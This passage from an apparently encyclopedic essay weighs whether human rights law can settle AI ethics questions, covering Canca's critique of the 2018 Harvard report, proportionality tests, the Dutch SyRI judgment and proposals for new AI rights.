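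Companies also tend to promise what the law already requires. Rudschies and colleagues found that private sector documents favored privacy, non-discrimination and safety, all areas with existing legislation. The high shares for privacy and fairness in the Harvard study may therefore partly reflect companies restating their legal duties.

The best answer to Munn is that a vague principle can still lead to a definite duty. "Be fair" does not specify which measure of fairness a lender should use, and no wording could do so for every case. But a guideline can require the lender to choose a measure, give reasons for it, test the system against it and tell applicants which one it chose. An outsider can check whether the lender did those things. Enforcement can come from outside the guideline, such as from a law that adopts it or a certificate that makes a company liable for false claims.

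Fjeld's team largely accept the point about enforcement. They write that a set of principles alone is unlikely to be "more than gently persuasive", and that its effect depends on the laws, policies and professional habits around it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes, from later evidence, that the early documents converged on principles but not on how to apply them. It presents the EU's AI Act as one answer, which regulates the data that go into a system instead of its outcomes. The 2018 report had already noted that better data cannot remove every unfairness, so even a binding law of this kind leaves part of the fairness principle unmet.

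## Whether human rights law can settle questions of AI ethics

In October 2018, a month after the 2018 report came out, Hilligoss returned to its argument in a short article with Vivek Krishnamurthy and Filippo Raso. They argued that AI must be "rights respecting" as well as ethical. They also wrote that human rights deserve "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI, in the one sentence the Berkman Klein Center quoted when it announced the article. This wording puts human rights first but leaves room for other aids, presumably including ethics.

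Cansu Canca, a philosopher who founded and directs the AI Ethics Lab, made the main published objection in July 2019. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, criticized the 2018 report and a blog post based on it, probably the October article.

### Canca's objection

Canca argues that the Universal Declaration offers no help when two goods, such as health and education, conflict and someone has to give up part of one to get more of the other. Working out that trade-off, she says, takes ethical reasoning. She describes her opponents as believing that the Declaration offers agreed and binding rules, while ethics is a matter of personal preference that people dispute endlessly and follow only out of goodwill. She disagrees, arguing that the Declaration's thirty articles command wide agreement because they are general, and that people agree about ethics at that level too, since almost everyone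 values health, education and justice.

Her example comes from the 2018 report's chapter on medical diagnosis. Raso and colleagues cited a system that correctly identified 72% of cancerous skin lesions, compared with 66% for dermatologists. They expected such tools to advance the right to life and, because healthier people can work and study, the rights to work and education. But developers need large amounts of health and genetic data to train the tools. An insurer could use such data to refuse someone coverage because of their genes, and police could search it for suspects. Raso and colleagues therefore listed a negative effect on privacy, but they did not advise whether anyone should build the tools.

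If engineers can train a good system without violating anyone's privacy, Canca points out, there is no conflict, and any reasonable framework would approve. But full respect for privacy might delay a tool that dying patients need now. Someone with only the Declaration to go by is then at a "dead end", she argues, while moral philosophers can continue:

- A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total benefit and harm, would try to get the most from the tool with the least damage to privacy.
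- A Kantian, who holds that people must never be treated merely as means, would start from patients' consent and then ask whether the same duty covers records without names.
- A theorist of social justice would look at how the decision affects different parts of society.

These approaches can lead to different decisions, and Canca does not explain how to choose between them. A utilitarian might use a million records without consent where a strict Kantian would refuse to use one. Canca accepts that there may be no single right answer and claims only that ethical reasoning can reach "a set of justifiable actions". Tasioulas (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* that when values conflict, some choices are worse than others, but there may be several acceptable ones and no best one. If he is right, it is unfair to fault human rights law for failing to produce a single answer.

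### Replacing ethics or adding to it

In the summary of their 2018 report, Hilligoss and her co-authors call for the debate on AI ethics to "expand". They did not propose to "just replace" ethics with human rights, as Canca claims. But Canca can still object that human rights law fails as a framework when rights conflict. She does not object to using the Declaration to spot problems, and calls it a good place to start.

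No published reply to Canca from Hilligoss or her co-authors has been found. The closest they came was in their 2018 report, written before Canca's criticism, where they argued that elected governments should decide how to share out AI's benefits and burdens. They did not explain how governments should make that decision.

Other writers have defended positions close to theirs. Before the EU adopted its AI Act, Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued that ethics and human rights are complementary and that neither can replace the other. It said human rights law should be the baseline, to which companies and governments can add ethical commitments. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, similarly call respect for human rights "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI. Tasioulas argues that a human rights framework would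 miss, for example, environmental damage from AI that matters apart from its effect on people, and the importance of mercy, which nobody has a right to.

None of these writers holds the view that Canca criticizes. But Chatham House rejects her other criticism, that human rights give no guidance when values conflict. It attributes that criticism to "some advocates of ethics" without naming her.

### How courts weigh rights

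A few rights are absolute. No government may torture or enslave anyone, even in a war or an emergency, as Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, explain. Many others, including privacy and free expression, are relative, which means that a state may limit them under certain conditions. Courts and UN committees usually check the conditions by asking a series of questions:

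1. Has the state interfered with the right at all?
2. Does a law allow the interference, and is it clear enough for people to adjust their behavior to it? (legality)
3. Does the interference serve an accepted aim, such as public safety, health or the rights of others?
4. Is there a pressing need for it, and would a less intrusive measure do? (necessity)
5. Does the benefit justify the harm to the right? (proportionality)

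Canca goes straight from the Declaration to national laws, leaving out the treaties and international courts in between. Even the Declaration addresses limits on rights: Article 29 allows them only by law and for purposes such as protecting other people's rights. The 2018 report relies on the treaties as well as the Declaration and mentions the conditions under which states may restrict speech, but it does not use such tests to resolve the diagnosis case.

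Suppose a public hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on patients' records without their consent. Human rights law would require a clear law that permits this and a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. The necessity test would stop the hospital from using genetic data if scans were enough, or from keeping names in the records if it could remove them. A judge can apply these requirements without choosing between utilitarian and Kantian ethics.

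Proportionality is harder to assess, because the judge has to decide whether catching 60 more cancers in every 1,000 justifies using the records of, say, 100,000 people without their consent. No treaty sets out how to weigh one against the other, so the judge has to make a moral judgment, as Canca would expect.

The answer may also depend on who sues. If a patient complains about the use of her records, the court starts from her right to privacy, and the hospital has to justify using them. If another patient complains that the hospital is too slow to adopt a better test, the court starts from his right to health. The tests work better when a state limits someone's right for a public purpose than when two people's rights conflict.

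Human rights law is therefore a partial answer to Canca. It rules out some options and gives courts the authority to choose among the rest, publishing reasons that later courts can follow or criticize. But it still relies on ethical reasoning where the conflict is hardest.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case tested this approach on Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, an automated system the government used to look for benefit and tax fraud. SyRI linked up to 17 categories of data from municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax office and other bodies. The software gave points for warning signs, and a high enough total could lead to a "risk report" marking a person as worth investigating. Lawmakers' examples of these signs included a bank balance that had grown very quickly within a year.

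A coalition of civil society groups sued the state. On February 5, 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The judges did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough, because they thought it failed on other grounds. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, citing the state's uncontested estimate of €500 million to €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results and that stricter checks on new applications would solve the problem. The court replied that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, and that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks would be enough.

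The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance. The government kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt their behavior to it. It had no duty to tell people that they were the subject of a risk report, which could stay on file for two years. It had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that the system would make biased links based on poverty or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, the judges could not tell whether the safeguards against this were sufficient. No independent body reviewed projects before they began. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

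IAPP's *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* describes the ruling as among the first to strike down a welfare fraud system for breaching privacy. The ruling is good evidence that a conflict between privacy and another aim need not lead to Canca's dead end. However, the judges never had to decide how much privacy a given reduction in fraud is worth. They found that the state had not shown the balance to be fair, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. They also held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, so a more open version of SyRI, with independent review, might have forced them to weigh privacy against fraud reduction.

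The court also had to make a value judgment when it accepted that there was a pressing need. European human rights law gives governments some discretion on such points, known as the margin of appreciation, and the judges applied it here. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* called this part of the ruling "somewhat disappointing". The case differs from Canca's example, which involved a clash between two human rights, because the state was defending public money and trust in the welfare system.

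### Who has to obey

Canca says her opponents see human rights as binding and ethics as voluntary. This is broadly right for states. The Netherlands is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Dutch constitution required the court to apply it. But the result depended on this regional treaty. The judges found that the privacy clause of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a global treaty, added nothing in this case. People in countries outside the European Convention would need another enforceable law.

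Companies have weaker obligations, since the UN Guiding Principles do not bind them. When a social media company decides whether to remove a hostile post, for example, it may have to weigh one user's free expression against another's safety. Raso and colleagues call this an "unenviable challenge" and note that, without government policy, companies choose whose rights come first. The company's staff can ask whether removing the post is necessary and proportionate, but unless a law requires this, it is voluntary, much like following an ethics guideline.

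Chatham House still sees a practical advantage in human rights, because courts can give victims a remedy for a breach of rights but not for a breach of ethics. Kriebitz and Corrigan point out that human rights law was designed to govern states. To address this, they propose a new binding treaty, the "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights", which more than 50 experts helped to develop.

### Is ethics too disputed to be useful?

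Chatham House also objects that there is no international consensus on what AI ethics requires. Published principles differ in substance and terminology, which makes it hard for companies to know their responsibilities and for the public to know what to expect.

Hilligoss's second report, from 2020, offers some evidence that it is an exaggeration to call ethics too disputed to guide anyone, though the report does not draw this conclusion. The AI principles documents it examined agree widely on which topics matter. They disagree over what the shared words mean, which fits Canca's account well, since she expects people to agree on general values and disagree about how to apply them. The agreement is also not wholly separate from human rights, which most of the documents mention.

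Human rights law has the advantage that governments have already negotiated it through a long political process. Chatham House compares today's support for AI ethics to that for human rights in the 1940s, when the idea was popular but people had not agreed on what it meant. Governments had to negotiate the Declaration and then the two covenants, and Chatham House sees no evidence that a separate agreement on AI ethics would be easier to reach.

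Prabhakaran and colleagues think this shared basis matters for engineers, who may otherwise build Western values into systems used worldwide. They see human rights as a promising alternative because the idea has some support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. They acknowledge that critics consider human rights a Western imposition, but reply that anti-colonial movements have also relied on them.

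### Proposals for new rights

In December 2025, Shany, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued in *Is it time to reconsider our human rights* that existing law is not enough. He finds recent legal instruments on AI incomplete and often either too specific or too general. He proposes an international AI bill of human rights with seven entries: access to AI, privacy, freedom from algorithmic bias, transparency, protection from manipulation, human decision-making and accountability for harm. Five of these closely match themes in the 2020 study (privacy, fairness, transparency, human control and accountability), so his proposal would turn many of the commitments in AI principles documents into rights.

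More specific rights would make some cases easier. In the SyRI case, a right to a meaningful explanation would have directly addressed the government's secrecy, which the court had to consider under the right to private life. But a longer list of rights creates new conflicts. Under Shany's list, a patient waiting for a diagnosis could invoke the right of access to AI while another patient invoked the right to privacy to keep her records out of the training data, and a judge would still have to decide which right should give way.
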